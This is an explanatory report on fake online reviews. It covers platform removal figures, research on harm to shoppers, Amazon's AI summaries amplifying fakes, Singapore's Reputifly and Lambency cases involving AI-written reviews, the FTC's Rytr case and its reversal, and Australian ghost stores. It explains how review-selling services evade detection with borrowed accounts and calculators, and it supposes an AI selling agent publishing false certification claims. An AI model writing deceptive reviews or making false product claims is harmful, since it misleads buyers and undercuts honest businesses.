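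The Amazon figures come from the company's own announcements, and it gave no exact number for 2025. Trustpilot's chief executive gave its 2023 figure in Fortune (2024), and its other two figures appear in NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The 7.8 million were 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted in 2025. Trustpilot warned that "bad actors" were using AI to expand their operations, but this total does not separate AI-written fakes from human-written ones.

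Removals at Trustpilot rose by 73% in a year. Trustpilot may have received more fakes, detected more of the same number, or lowered its standard of proof. The total of 7.8 million removals doesn't show how many fakes there were. There were about eight million if Trustpilot caught nearly all of them, and nearly 16 million if it caught half. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that automated systems made 91% of the removals. This is the share handled by software rather than staff, not the share of fakes caught. The 7.8 million also includes genuine reviews removed by mistake. If Trustpilot wrongly removed even 1% of genuine submissions, those mistakes would account for more than 600,000 of the removals.

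Outsiders have also studied the fake reviews that stay up. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes how the British consumer group Which? created a fictitious company and bought reviews for it from a broker. Within three weeks the company had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category. Two accounts posted the same review, which said in French that the company and its reviews were fake. On Facebook, the 19 profiles that praised the company had also reviewed 168 other businesses, the kind of overlap that network detection relies on. Facebook first removed 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? reported, and took more than a month to remove the rest. The test is several years old and the platforms have since changed their systems, but it found fake reviews that the platforms had missed, which removal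 totals leave out.

Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports a study that tracked 2.7 million reviews from outside Google and recorded which ones disappeared. This method cannot detect reviews that Google blocked before publication, and reviewers may have deleted some of the reviews that disappeared. Reviews naming members of staff disappeared at almost the same rate as others, although Google had adopted a rule on them in April, so the adoption of a rule is apparently weak evidence that it is enforced.

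In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million after findings about the authenticity and representativeness of reviews on its site. Trustpilot disputes the conclusions and says it will appeal, according to Business Quarter.

### Who loses from fake reviews

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) distinguishes two ways fake reviews can hurt shoppers on Amazon. Shoppers may buy a worse product because its rating is inflated (misinformation), or they may pass over a good product because hearing about fake reviews has led them to discount honest ratings too (mistrust).

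The researchers measured misinformation using products whose sellers had bought reviews, and mistrust using an incentivized survey that asked shoppers how common they thought fake reviews were. They put both into a model of how people choose between products and simulated Amazon without fake reviews. They found that fake reviews made shoppers worse off, moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and ultimately harmed Amazon too. Products with purchased reviews sold 27.2% more units on average, even though their sellers raised prices, according to a summary in UCLA Anderson Review.

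Most of the loss came from misinformation. Mistrust also caused bad purchases, but it lowered prices, which largely made up for them. When shoppers trust star ratings less, a highly rated product loses some of its advantage over its rivals, and sellers have to compete harder on price.

The paper also finds that platforms have limited incentives to police fake reviews. One likely reason is that a platform that quietly deletes them immediately loses the sales they brought, while shoppers go on distrusting the ratings because they do not know that the ratings have improved. Brokers recruited people to write the reviews in this study, so it does not measure the effect of AI-written ones. If shoppers cannot tell AI-written reviews from human-written ones, as the experiment by Meng and colleagues suggests, there is little reason to expect each AI-written review to have a weaker effect.

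### Summaries that give fake reviews more weight

Many shoppers now read a summary instead of the reviews. Amazon introduced AI-written summaries in August 2023 and placed them above the reviews. According to *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026), Amazon's software first picks out themes that many reviews mention, such as "battery life". It then assesses whether the reviews that mention each theme are favorable, and a language model turns the result into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the chosen themes do not affect the summary, whereas an average star rating counts every review equally.

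Fake reviews fit this procedure well because they tend to praise the same general merits. A customer who used the product might complain about a hinge that squeaks in cold weather, but somebody writing for a refund has less to draw on. In archived Amazon data, the likely fakes averaged 61 words against 45 for the other reviews, were slightly more positive even than other five-star reviews, and resembled each other more. When Zhai and Ching ran a standard theme-finding method, 50.4% of the likely fakes mentioned a common theme, compared with 41.7% of the others. At those rates, fakes that made up 20% of a product's reviews would make up only about 23% of the reviews behind its summary.

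The researchers then collected the summaries of 16,921 products on sale in September 2025. They treated a product as suspicious if RateBud, a commercial site that grades the credibility of Amazon reviews, gave it a C or worse. Summaries of suspicious products were about a tenth of a star more positive than those of other products on the same page of search results, after adjusting for star ratings. After the summaries appeared, suspicious products rose in the sales rankings by about 20% relative to others, while products sold by Amazon itself, which very rarely have fake reviews, fell by about 10%.

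Nobody outside Amazon knows for certain which of these products had fake reviews. RateBud's grades depend partly on the text of the reviews, so products whose reviews all sound alike may get both a poor grade and a summary that covers more of those reviews, whether or not anyone paid for them. But similar wording alone does not easily explain why the difference between the summaries of Amazon's own products and those of other sellers disappeared above about $100, where fakes cost more because reviewers usually have to buy the product. The 20% climb is more doubtful. It is large for a tenth of a star, and Amazon may have changed other things for small sellers in the same period, although the rankings had not diverged significantly before the summaries appeared.

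A more accurate summarizer would not solve the problem, because the software already does what Amazon designed it to do, which is find common themes. Doing that more efficiently would favor the fakes even more. Amazon could instead leave reviews from suspicious clusters out of the summary, even when it lacks the proof to delete them. An honest customer who was wrongly suspected would then lose some influence on the summary, but their review would stay up.

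## The Singapore service that sold AI-written reviews to about 100 businesses

On 30 September 2026 the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS), which enforces the country's competition and fair trading laws, announced that it had acted against a seller of fake reviews and 45 businesses that had bought them. The seller, Julian Tung Yan Kai, was the sole director of Reputifly, a digital marketing company that sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses through two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG. It was the commission's largest fake-review investigation to date by number of businesses, according to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026). Tung had started the service in or before 2023, at least two years and nine months before the announcement.

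### What the customers paid for

Packages cost between S$139 and S$219, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). The reviews appeared at intervals on Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Yelp, Trustpilot and the Singapore marketplace Carousell. Customers managed their ratings through a dashboard that drew on the business's genuine reviews, presumably so that the AI-written ones would mention the same dishes or treatments. Customers could also edit the text.

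The websites also offered a rating calculator. The arithmetic behind such a tool is short. If a business has n reviews with an average of a stars and wants an average of t, the number of extra five-star reviews it needs is

k = n × (t − a) / (5 − t)

A hair salon with 40 reviews averaging 3.9 would need 15 five-star reviews to reach 4.2 and 48 to reach 4.5. With 400 reviews at the same average, it would need ten times as many. The same number of fake reviews therefore raises ratings most for small businesses with few real ones. The businesses that later apologized included a hair salon and a funeral company.

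Reputifly promised to replace up to 30% of a customer's reviews if a platform removed them. This weakens removal as a deterrent, because a customer who has a fifth of their fake reviews removed loses nothing as long as the replacements stay up. The promise probably cost Reputifly little. *Inside Singapore’s fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) reported that the Singapore broadcaster CNA found listings offering S$1 to S$2 per review. If Reputifly's posters earned about that much, replacing three reviews out of ten would have cost it S$6 at most. The cap doesn't show how many reviews the platforms were removing.

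### Software wrote the reviews and people posted them

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to deceive | The customer, by buying a package |
| Working out how many reviews to buy | Software |
| Writing the reviews | AI, with edits by the customer |
| Recruiting and paying posters | Reputifly |
| Posting | People recruited on the messaging app Telegram |

Reputifly also admitted taking steps to make the reviews look authentic. A person at each business decided to deceive, and the software supplied text and arithmetic, with no selling agent involved.

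People still posted the reviews because review sites check the account as well as the text. An account used for years to rate cafés and upload holiday pictures has a history that takes a long time to fake. A program can open a hundred new accounts in an afternoon, but they will all have the same short history, and the platforms' behavior checks are good at detecting that. Strangers on Telegram already have suitable accounts and will lend them for the price of a bus fare, so there was also little to gain from automating the posting. Some posting is automated, though, since some of the review websites that Osborne studied coordinate bots.

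Paid posting is older than language models. Conventus Law (2018) described a company that admitted to having up to 80,000 fake reviewers in the region, including Singapore. Sixth Tone reported that an app in China recruited hundreds of thousands of gig workers to post billions of fake reviews. One vendor asked a 68-year-old retiree in Shanghai to order a pair of shoes for 199 yuan ($28) and paste in a review that the vendor would supply, in return for a refund plus 10 yuan. Because the vendor already supplied the text, a language model could take over the writing without changing how the reviews were posted.

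The business model was not new. In March 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dealt with Total SEO, a marketing company that wrote fake reviews for its clients (CMA, *Fake online reviews*). The difference was that AI let Reputifly produce fitting text for a restaurant, a funeral company and a hamper shop without employing writers. That probably helped a small company serve about 100 customers, though nobody has shown how many it could have served without AI.

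An AI agent with the right tools could plausibly also take over Reputifly's share of the work, which was finding people to post reviews, messaging them, checking that the reviews had appeared and sending payment. The agent would still have to hire people, or find some other source of accounts with a believable past.

### Lambency Detailing, which needed no posters

A case from the previous year involved Lambency Detailing, a car-cleaning brand in Singapore. Its owner, Quantum Globe, admitted to posting fake five-star reviews for two years on Sgcarmart, a site for buying and selling cars, according to *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) by CCCS, the commission's abbreviation at the time. The company had ChatGPT write each review to match the service a real customer had received. It then posted the review under that customer's name,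 with the car's registration number and a photograph of it, without asking the customer.

Sgcarmart gave businesses a QR code that let customers leave feedback without an account on Sgcarmart, Facebook or Google. This made reviewing easy for honest customers, but it also let Quantum Globe post all the reviews itself. It did not need credible accounts because its records of real customers made the reviews credible.

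Those records also led to the company being caught. A customer found a review under her own name and complained, which led the commission to open an investigation in January 2025. It found seven more customers whose details the company had used in the same way. The commission's software also found large numbers of suspicious five-star reviews posted on particular dates. Sgcarmart could have looked for the same bursts earlier.

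The commission's first fake-review case began in the same way, with a business using the identity of someone who could recognize it. The furniture retailer Loft Home Furnishing published fake reviews on its own website between November 2022 and August 2023, until customers complained that reviews they had not written carried their initials (Seow, 2024, *Loft Home Furnishing caught putting fake 5-star reviews on website, gets warning*).

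Reputifly's method created no such witness. A paid poster has no reason to complain, and a diner misled by an invented review will usually just think the meal was disappointing. CCS has apparently not made public what led it to the service, and AsiaOne's account of the announcement does not explain it. A competitor, a former poster or a customer may have tipped off the commission, or it may have seen the websites itself, since a service called BuyReviewSG has to be easy for its customers to find. CNA's own investigation, published on 29 September, cannot have been the trigger, because the commission announced agreements with 45 businesses the next day.

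It would help to know how the service was exposed. If ordinary monitoring by the commission or a platform caught it, similar services are at risk too. If it took a disgruntled insider, a better-run service might have gone on for years. Nobody needed to detect AI-written text in either Lambency's case or Loft's, which is fortunate because detection is unreliable for short reviews.

### What happened to the buyers and the seller

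CCS split its investigation into two phases. The first covered Reputifly and 47 of its customers, 45 of which admitted buying fake reviews. Those 45 gave undertakings, or formal promises to the regulator, to stop buying fake reviews and remove the ones they had bought. They must also publish an apology for six months on their websites and social media accounts and at their premises. The other two declined to give undertakings on the commission's terms, so CCS is still investigating them and may take firmer action.

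Reputifly admitted aiding and abetting the unfair practices. It undertook to stop selling reviews and to publish an apology on its website for six months, and volunteered to donate the proceeds to charity, The Business Times reported. The commission's action did not cover the maker of the AI that wrote the text. American regulators tested whether such a company can be liable when they brought a case against the writing service Rytr.

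AsiaOne's report of the settlement mentions no fine. *Singapore*, which the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote after the Lambency case, does not list a fine imposed by the commission itself among the remedies. It says the commission can ask a court to declare a practice unfair and to issue an injunction against it, possibly with further orders, and that a business that disobeys may be in contempt of court. For a first offense, then, a business that refused to give an undertaking risked a court order to do roughly what the undertaking required, plus the cost and publicity of a hearing.

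Australia has taken a harsher approach. In 2023 a South Australian electrical and plumbing business was fined A$125,000 after the state's Commissioner for Consumer Affairs took it and a related company to the Federal Court, according to Consumer and Business Services (2023), the state's consumer agency. The two companies had posted 148 fake reviews and submitted ten fake proofs of purchase. The fine was about A$845 per review, many times what a fake review costs. However, most of the reviews dated from 2017 to 2019, so the penalty came about four years later. It also affected only one group of companies, whereas CCS announced admissions from 45 businesses at once.

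Giving away the proceeds is a weak deterrent by itself. A seller who must hand over all earnings if caught, and keeps them otherwise, can expect to keep a share 1 − f of them, where f is the chance of getting caught. That amount is never negative, so the seller has no financial reason to stay out of the trade unless something else is at stake. Total sales may also have been modest, between S$13,900 and S$21,900 if each of the 100 customers bought a single package, though some may have bought several.

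The apologies are probably the stronger part of the remedy, at least for the buyers. A salon that has to display one at its entrance for six months will lose some of the trust that it paid Reputifly to create. The buyers' risk of being caught also rose sharply once the commission found their supplier, because one supplier's records can identify every customer. The commission is using that risk to encourage buyers to come forward. Its second phase covers the rest of Reputifly's customers and other businesses that may have bought reviews, and the commission has promised to look favorably on those that do so before it starts investigating them. Competition authorities use a similar offer to break up price-fixing cartels.

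A public apology works only on a business that wants to keep its name. The 45 buyers had premises and regular customers, so they could not easily close and reopen under new names. Reputifly's apology appears on a company website that may have few visitors, and someone running such a service could start again under another name. In the Lambency case, the commission addressed this by requiring the company's director to give a personal undertaking that covers any business he controls.

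### Getting the reviews taken down

On the day of the announcement, Harmony Funeral Care, one of the 45 businesses, said in its apology that four fake reviews were still visible although it had reported all of them to the platforms, according to AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026). The company had replied publicly under the four reviews, saying they did not reflect genuine customer experiences. A business cannot remove a review posted from someone else's account, so it has to wait for the platform to remove it or persuade the poster to delete it.

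The Lambency undertakings required Quantum Globe to contact the customers whose details it used between October 2024 and January 2025, run a feedback channel for six months, and remove any review confirmed as fake within eight working days. But the company had been posting fakes for two years, so anyone whose name it used before October 2024 would have to see one of the public notices and then report the review. It might have been simpler to make the company check its own records and list every review it wrote.

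Sgcarmart told the commission that it was considering a confirmation step by text message or email. This would have been an obstacle for Quantum Globe, which would have needed a separate phone number or email address for each invented submission, but not for Reputifly, whose posters had their own phones.

### The wider trade

Reputifly was one of several suppliers. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) identified six businesses, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator, that had ordered fake reviews from two suppliers. The commission has named restaurants, doctors, lawyers and tuition agencies as buyers, according to Rahman. A fake review of a doctor or lawyer can do more damage than one of a restaurant because clients find it hard to judge the service even after receiving it.

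Some people also sell the removal of reviews. In June 2026 the Singapore electrical retailer Gain City received a flood of one-star Google reviews over two weeks, along with offers to remove them for payment (Chen, 2026, *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks*). The people making the offers reached employees through the showroom numbers on the company's Google profile. Easily generated text also helps this kind of extortion, and the victim can do little except report each review and wait.

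The trade in Amazon reviews also recruits through social media. Rajvardhan Oak, a doctoral student who studied it, first came across it in a Facebook advertisement for a free robot vacuum cleaner, according to UC Davis' *Inside the Underground Market for Fake Amazon Reviews*. Osborne points out in the report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project that honest sellers with no effective way to complain are tempted to buy reviews themselves. This may explain why ordinary local firms become customers of a service like Reputifly.

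Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating how Amazon markets its reviews and ratings, including whether the company has a "business interest" in letting fakes remain. It has made no finding against Amazon. Osborne does not expect awareness campaigns to achieve much and would place duties on platforms instead. Platforms that host reviews would have to detect and report fakes and punish the businesses behind them, for example by ranking their products lower in search results. Social media companies would have to restrict searches for review groups and check their advertisers more carefully.

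The duties on social media companies target the recruitment of posters, the part of the trade that AI has changed least. If Telegram had made it harder to recruit strangers, Reputifly would have had fewer accounts for posting its AI-written reviews. However, recruiters could move to another app, and Osborne notes that many people in the trade are outside Canada. A Canadian regulator could not easily find a local supplier with local customers and make them apologize on their own premises, as CCS did.

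## The US case against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused the AI writing service Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled, but fifteen months after announcing the case the FTC cancelled the settlement because it now held that the facts it had alleged did not amount to a violation. In the later Reputifly case, Singapore's commission did not pursue the maker of the AI behind the reviews.

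### What the tool did

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 templates for emails, blog posts, product descriptions and other texts. From April 2021 one of them was "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a subscriber chose a language and a tone such as "convincing" or "critical", typed some keywords, and received up to three versions of a review to copy. Rytr did not post the reviews. Unlimited text cost $29 a month.

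The tool made up details that users left out. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review by someone claiming to be "a roofer by trade" who had used the company for more than two years.

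Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 630 had each generated more than 100. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Even if every request produced three versions of a review, that subscriber made about 420 requests a day, far more than anyone needs to describe their own purchases. The subscription cost $29 for the month, or less than a tenth of a cent per review.

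Posting reviews costs more than generating them. Placing all 39,200 on other companies' sites would have cost at least S$39,200 at the S$1 to S$2 per review that sellers advertised in Singapore. The subscriber may have posted only a few, or put them on their own shop's site, where posting is free. The records show how many reviews subscribers generated, but the FTC did not say where any of them were posted.

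### The order of December 2024

The commissioners made the settlement final on 16 December 2024 by three votes to two. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials, and required it to keep records and report on its compliance. Rytr paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had already withdrawn the template.

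The ban depended on how Rytr presented its product, so the company could still sell a general writing tool, which will usually write a review if asked. The owner of Lambency Detailing in Singapore used only ChatGPT to produce fake reviews. Three consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict its output when a request was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) refused because it considered the ban broad enough. The groups' proposal would have covered the bulk generation of reviews shown in Rytr's records, whatever the template was called.

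### Supplying the means to deceive

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC charged Rytr with both unfairness and deception. To prove deception, it normally has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Rytr had told shoppers nothing, so the FTC relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a company breaks the law by equipping others to deceive the public.

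Ferguson (2024) explained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the doctrine is about a century old. In a case from that time, a clothing company had falsely labeled its goods as wool, and argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops that bought them knew the truth. The Supreme Court held the company responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

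The FTC argued that Rytr provided the means of deception because its tool writes reviews containing details that the user never supplied, and a user who posts such a review deceives the people who read it. This argument depends on users posting the reviews, but the FTC did not identify a single one that had been posted.

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and only he and one other commissioner remained. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they listed three situations in which courts and the FTC had applied the doctrine, and held that the complaint fit none of them.

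| A supplier can be liable if | Earlier example | Why the complaint against Rytr fell short |
|---|---|---|
| it gives sellers deceptive marketing material | a manufacturer supplied misleading list prices, which retailers repeated | the FTC did not allege that Rytr itself made such material, or that any customer used a false review |
| its product is inherently deceptive | companies made punch boards for illegal lotteries | people can use the tool to draft honest reviews |
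| it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law | a clockmaker licensed its trademark to a firm that it knew was misleading buyers | the FTC did not allege that Rytr knew of unlawful use, or that anyone published the reviews |

The finding about marketing material is open to dispute. Rytr's software, not its customer, invented the dog's shinier coat, so the falsehood began with the supplier, as it did with the wool labels. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, replied that users chose the tone and decided whether to change the draft or post it, so any false statement would be theirs. That argument fits somebody writing one review, but it is less convincing for somebody who generated 39,200 in a month and could not have checked them all. Still, a draft misleads nobody until it is published.

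The FTC alleged in 2024 that the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. Ferguson accepted that he might have supported the case if this were true, but he thought it implausible, because writing a good review takes time and a first draft helps. The 2025 order goes further and states that the complaint itself acknowledged a legitimate use, but the paragraph it cites states only that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort.

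Rytr's records could have helped to settle whether the tool had lawful uses. The FTC gave figures for the heaviest users but not for subscribers who generated two or three reviews, so it is impossible to tell what share of customers might have been honest. A tool with a thousand honest users and 24 abusers clearly has lawful uses, even if the 24 generated most of the text.

The biggest obstacle was the knowledge requirement. The doctrine covers a supplier that merely has "reason to know", and thousands of reviews of counterfeit-style handbags ought to make a supplier suspicious, but the 2024 complaint did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked at the records, received a warning or discussed what heavy users were doing. Ferguson also pointed out that the FTC had recently accepted the need for such proof. It had proposed making suppliers liable for helping people impersonate businesses or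 government bodies. After objections that this would catch unwitting suppliers, it limited the proposal to those that knew or had reason to know.

### Pencils, printers and bulk use

Ferguson's best-known objection was that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper, printers, smartphones and billboards, since people can use all of these to publish false advertisements. He drew support from copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony responsible for illegal copying with its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it allowed liability for the makers of file-sharing software, because they had distributed it intending to promote infringement. Ferguson also thought the theory endangered free speech, because it could reach word processors.

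The majority had answered critics from the software industry and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz when it approved the final order. The FTC wrote that merely offering a review generator would not break the law. It said the case rested on its particular facts, which were that Rytr's tool generated unlimited detailed reviews from minimal input and that subscribers produced them by the thousand.

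This answer has some merit. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's software added facts of its own, and unlike a pencil maker, Rytr had a record of what people wrote with its product. The difference would have carried more weight if the FTC had shown what Rytr did with those records. Continuing to serve a customer after seeing 39,200 reviews of replica goods is different from never opening the file, and the complaint didn't establish which Rytr did.

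### The charge of unfairness

The second charge, unfairness, did not require a false statement by anyone in particular. A practice counts as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The 2024 majority argued that a glut of fake reviews would lead shoppers to waste money and would take sales from honest businesses. It said shoppers could not protect themselves because the reviews looked authentic. The later experiment by Meng and colleagues, in which people did no better than chance at telling fake reviews from real ones, supports this, and the 2025 order did not dispute it. The majority also saw no benefit in unlimited false reviews to weigh against the harm.

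The 2025 Commission rejected the argument on both injury and benefits. It saw no likely injury, because the FTC had not alleged that any review had reached a reader, and it saw benefits in a tool that saves people time. Holyoak had given the example of a dog owner who would not have thought to mention shedding, but might see it in the draft, remember that the shedding had got worse, and correct the review, making it more useful to other buyers.

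The majority's argument on injury was stronger than the reversal suggests. The statute covers practices that are *likely* to cause harm, so the FTC did not have to wait until somebody had lost money. One subscriber signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. A business is not its own customer, so it is hard to think of an honest reason for this. Still, a single published fake review would have been much stronger evidence, and the FTC could have started looking for one with the garage door companies in 13 cities whose names it had.

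### Why the order fell, and what remains of it

The 2025 decision was partly a matter of policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The reversal was the first FTC action to carry out that instruction, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Commission reasoned that an order that rests on no violation protects nobody, so any burden it imposes is undue. It did not estimate the burden, which was probably small because Rytr had withdrawn the template before the settlement.

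Such reversals are unusual. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* found only a handful of cases in 25 years in which the FTC reopened a decision on its own initiative, nearly always to modify it. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) accused the agency of putting technology companies' profits ahead of people.

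Rytr agreed to the order in 2024 and to its cancellation in 2025, so no judge ruled on either reading of the law. Holyoak had warned in the first dissent that settlements let the FTC advance theories that a court would probably reject. The present Commission's reading does not bind the courts either, and a future majority could return to the earlier one.

### What a successful complaint would need

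The reversal gives a fairly clear guide to what was missing. Under the doctrine of "means and instrumentalities", a complaint about a tool with honest uses would have to show that

- a customer published particular reviews or other text made with the tool,
- the published text was false in a way that mattered to buyers, and
- the maker knew, or had reason to know, what that customer was doing and kept supplying the tool.

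Evidence of knowledge could come from complaints, a platform's notice, staff messages, or advertising that promoted the tool for faking reviews. If the tool had no real use except deception, the FTC could argue that it was inherently deceptive and would not need to prove knowledge about each customer. An unfairness charge doesn't require proof of knowledge, but it does require evidence of likely harm and a fair weighing of that harm against the benefits to other users.

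The FTC could have searched the web for passages from Rytr's records to see whether any had been published. The search would have missed reviews that subscribers rewrote or posted on sites that had since closed, but one match would have answered the dissenters' main objection.

The FTC would have less to prove against a company that makes selling agents. Suppose an agent lists a space heater as certified for bathrooms when it is not, sells 2,000 of them, and answers 300 buyers who complain that theirs has no certificate. The company's usage logs would contain the false claim, the time the agent published it, the orders and the complaints. The FTC could not establish any of this from Rytr's records, because Rytr's software was no longer involved once the subscriber copied the text.

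Knowledge would still be hard to prove. The maker could have found the 300 complaints in its logs, but a court would have to decide whether complaints in an unread log give it "reason to know". The 2025 Commission was unwilling to infer knowledge from tens of thousands of reviews, though buyers' complaints are much better evidence of deception than the volume of text. The maker would be in a weaker position if its own monitoring had flagged the seller, or if an employee had opened a support ticket about the heaters. This gives makers a reason not to read their logs, since reading them increases their legal risk unless they act on what they find.

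A selling agent would also change the argument over deceptive material. Rytr could point to a human who chose whether to post each draft. If the seller never saw the heater's page, the only human decision was to use the agent, and the agent's maker looks more like a supplier of false labels. The maker could reply that the seller gave the instructions and the product data. The reasoning in the Rytr order does not settle that dispute.

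### The Consumer Review Rule

Some of these difficulties do not arise when the FTC pursues people who buy or sell fake reviews. Its Consumer Review Rule took effect on 21 October 2024, too late for the Rytr complaint. The commissioners who split over Rytr had adopted the Rule unanimously, and it covers fake reviews written by AI, according to Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum*.

The United States and Illinois describe the Rule's central provisions in their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) against a home-repair company. The Rule binds businesses and treats a review as fake if it materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was.

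| What the business does | What it must have known for the Rule to apply |
|---|---|
| Writes, creates or sells a fake review | The provision sets no knowledge requirement |
| Buys a fake review about itself or its products | It knew or should have known that the review was fake |
| Obtains a fake review from staff, agents or their close relatives for another site | It knew or should have known that the review was fake |

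In the United States, a service like Reputifly would break the Rule just by selling fake reviews, and its customers could not easily claim ignorance after editing the text themselves. It is less clear that a company like Rytr "creates" or "sells" reviews when its software drafts them. The 2025 Commission regarded the drafts as the users' own, so it would probably have found that Rytr does neither.

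These provisions don't cover a site that only hosts reviews when a stranger posts a fake one, because the site does none of the things in the table. British law does place duties on platforms. During the Rytr case, Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that tolerate such reviews, face too few consequences.

The Rule also prohibits suppressing negative reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are favorable. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. To obtain penalties, even from someone who wrote the fake reviews, the government must prove the knowledge required by a separate part of the FTC Act. If each review counts as one violation, a chance of about one in 5,300 of paying the full penalty would cancel the profit from a fake review that earns its buyer $10. However, the FTC has so far used the Rule in few cases.

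### Ten letters and a lawsuit

The FTC sent its first ten warning letters under the Rule on 22 December 2025, the day it cancelled the Rytr order. It did not name the recipients. Patterson, a lawyer at Covington, wrote on the firm's blog that some may have paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, or asked for reviews from people who had never used the product. Each company had five business days to send a plan for complying. The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the Rule.

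The next year the FTC settled with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helps children grow taller. Besides the claims about height, the agency objected to rewards for five-star reviews, fake reviews by employees and invented social media profiles, according to Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars*.

A larger case followed on 11 May 2026, when the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, Yosef Bernath. They allege that since at least 2018 the Chicago-area company has posed as thousands of local plumbers, electricians and heating firms. One supposed electrician's address was a donut shop, and a heating company's was a town fountain. Callers reached mostly overseas representatives, paid a fee, and often waited for a technician who never came. Meador (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, put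 the number of people deceived at more than 100,000 and their losses at tens of millions of dollars.

One supposed customer, "Lance Smith", left five-star reviews for 29 of the invented companies in different cities. Several praised a "highly skilled" team in nearly the same words, and the reply to one of them thanked "James". Other reviews came from accounts with email addresses at universities in Thailand and Kenya. The defendants admitted using outside firms, including search-optimization providers, to write or change reviews, and knowing that real customers had not written some of them.

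The United States and Illinois do not mention AI. The reviews were written when ChatGPT was widely available, and their bland, repetitive praise resembles what a language model produces from a one-line request, but a person filling in a template would produce much the same thing. If a model did write them, somebody used it carelessly. Asking for different wording each time would have hidden the most obvious sign, though not the reviewer with 29 electricians or the donut shop.

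The company received a formal demand for information in February 2024, 27 months before the lawsuit, and allegedly kept faking reviews afterwards. Minnesota sued it separately on similar grounds. Apparently, no settlement or judgment had become public by early December 2026. In October, the FTC (2026) filed another suit involving fake reviews, against people it accused of impersonating the government.

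Premium Home Service could owe less under the Rule because the "Lance Smith" reviews appeared around January 2024, nine months before the Rule took effect. Any federal penalties for fake reviews will depend on later ones. Illinois has asked for up to $100,000 for each deceptive act committed with intent to defraud, under a state law that applies regardless of the Rule.

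## Ghost stores in Australia: dropshippers posing as local shops

Premium Home Service allegedly posed as thousands of local tradespeople in the United States. In Australia, sellers of cheap clothing have also posed as local businesses. Australians use the term "ghost stores" for online shops that do this, usually to sell dropshipped goods. In July 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, issued public warnings about the operators of four such shops: Everly Melbourne, Willow & Grace Adelaide, Sophie & Claire and Double Bay Boutique. It alleged that the operators were based overseas, falsely claimed to be closing down, and passed off poor-quality clothes and shoes as high-quality ones.

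### From the advertisement to the refused refund

A ghost store usually finds customers through paid ads on Facebook and Instagram. Its name often includes an Australian city or suburb, and its website presents it as a small family boutique forced to close for financial reasons. Everything is heavily discounted in a sale that often "ends tonight". The ACCC believes these stores use the story to exploit people who want to support local businesses, and the deadline to hurry them into buying.

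The prices make these stores more convincing. Everly Melbourne offered a silk maxi dress for A$82.95, reduced from A$209.95. Gary Mortimer, a retail professor at Queensland University of Technology, points out that most people would expect little of a "leather" jacket costing A$19.74 on the discount site Temu. A dress that still costs more than A$80 after a 60% discount looks like a good-quality dress in an ordinary clearance sale.

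A supplier abroad then posts the goods. Buyers told the ACCC they had paid inflated prices for cheap, mass-produced clothes. Some orders never arrive, according to SBS News' *The new 'widespread' scam to watch out for this Black Friday*. Ghost stores don't usually steal card details, though some sites that copy a well-known retailer do.

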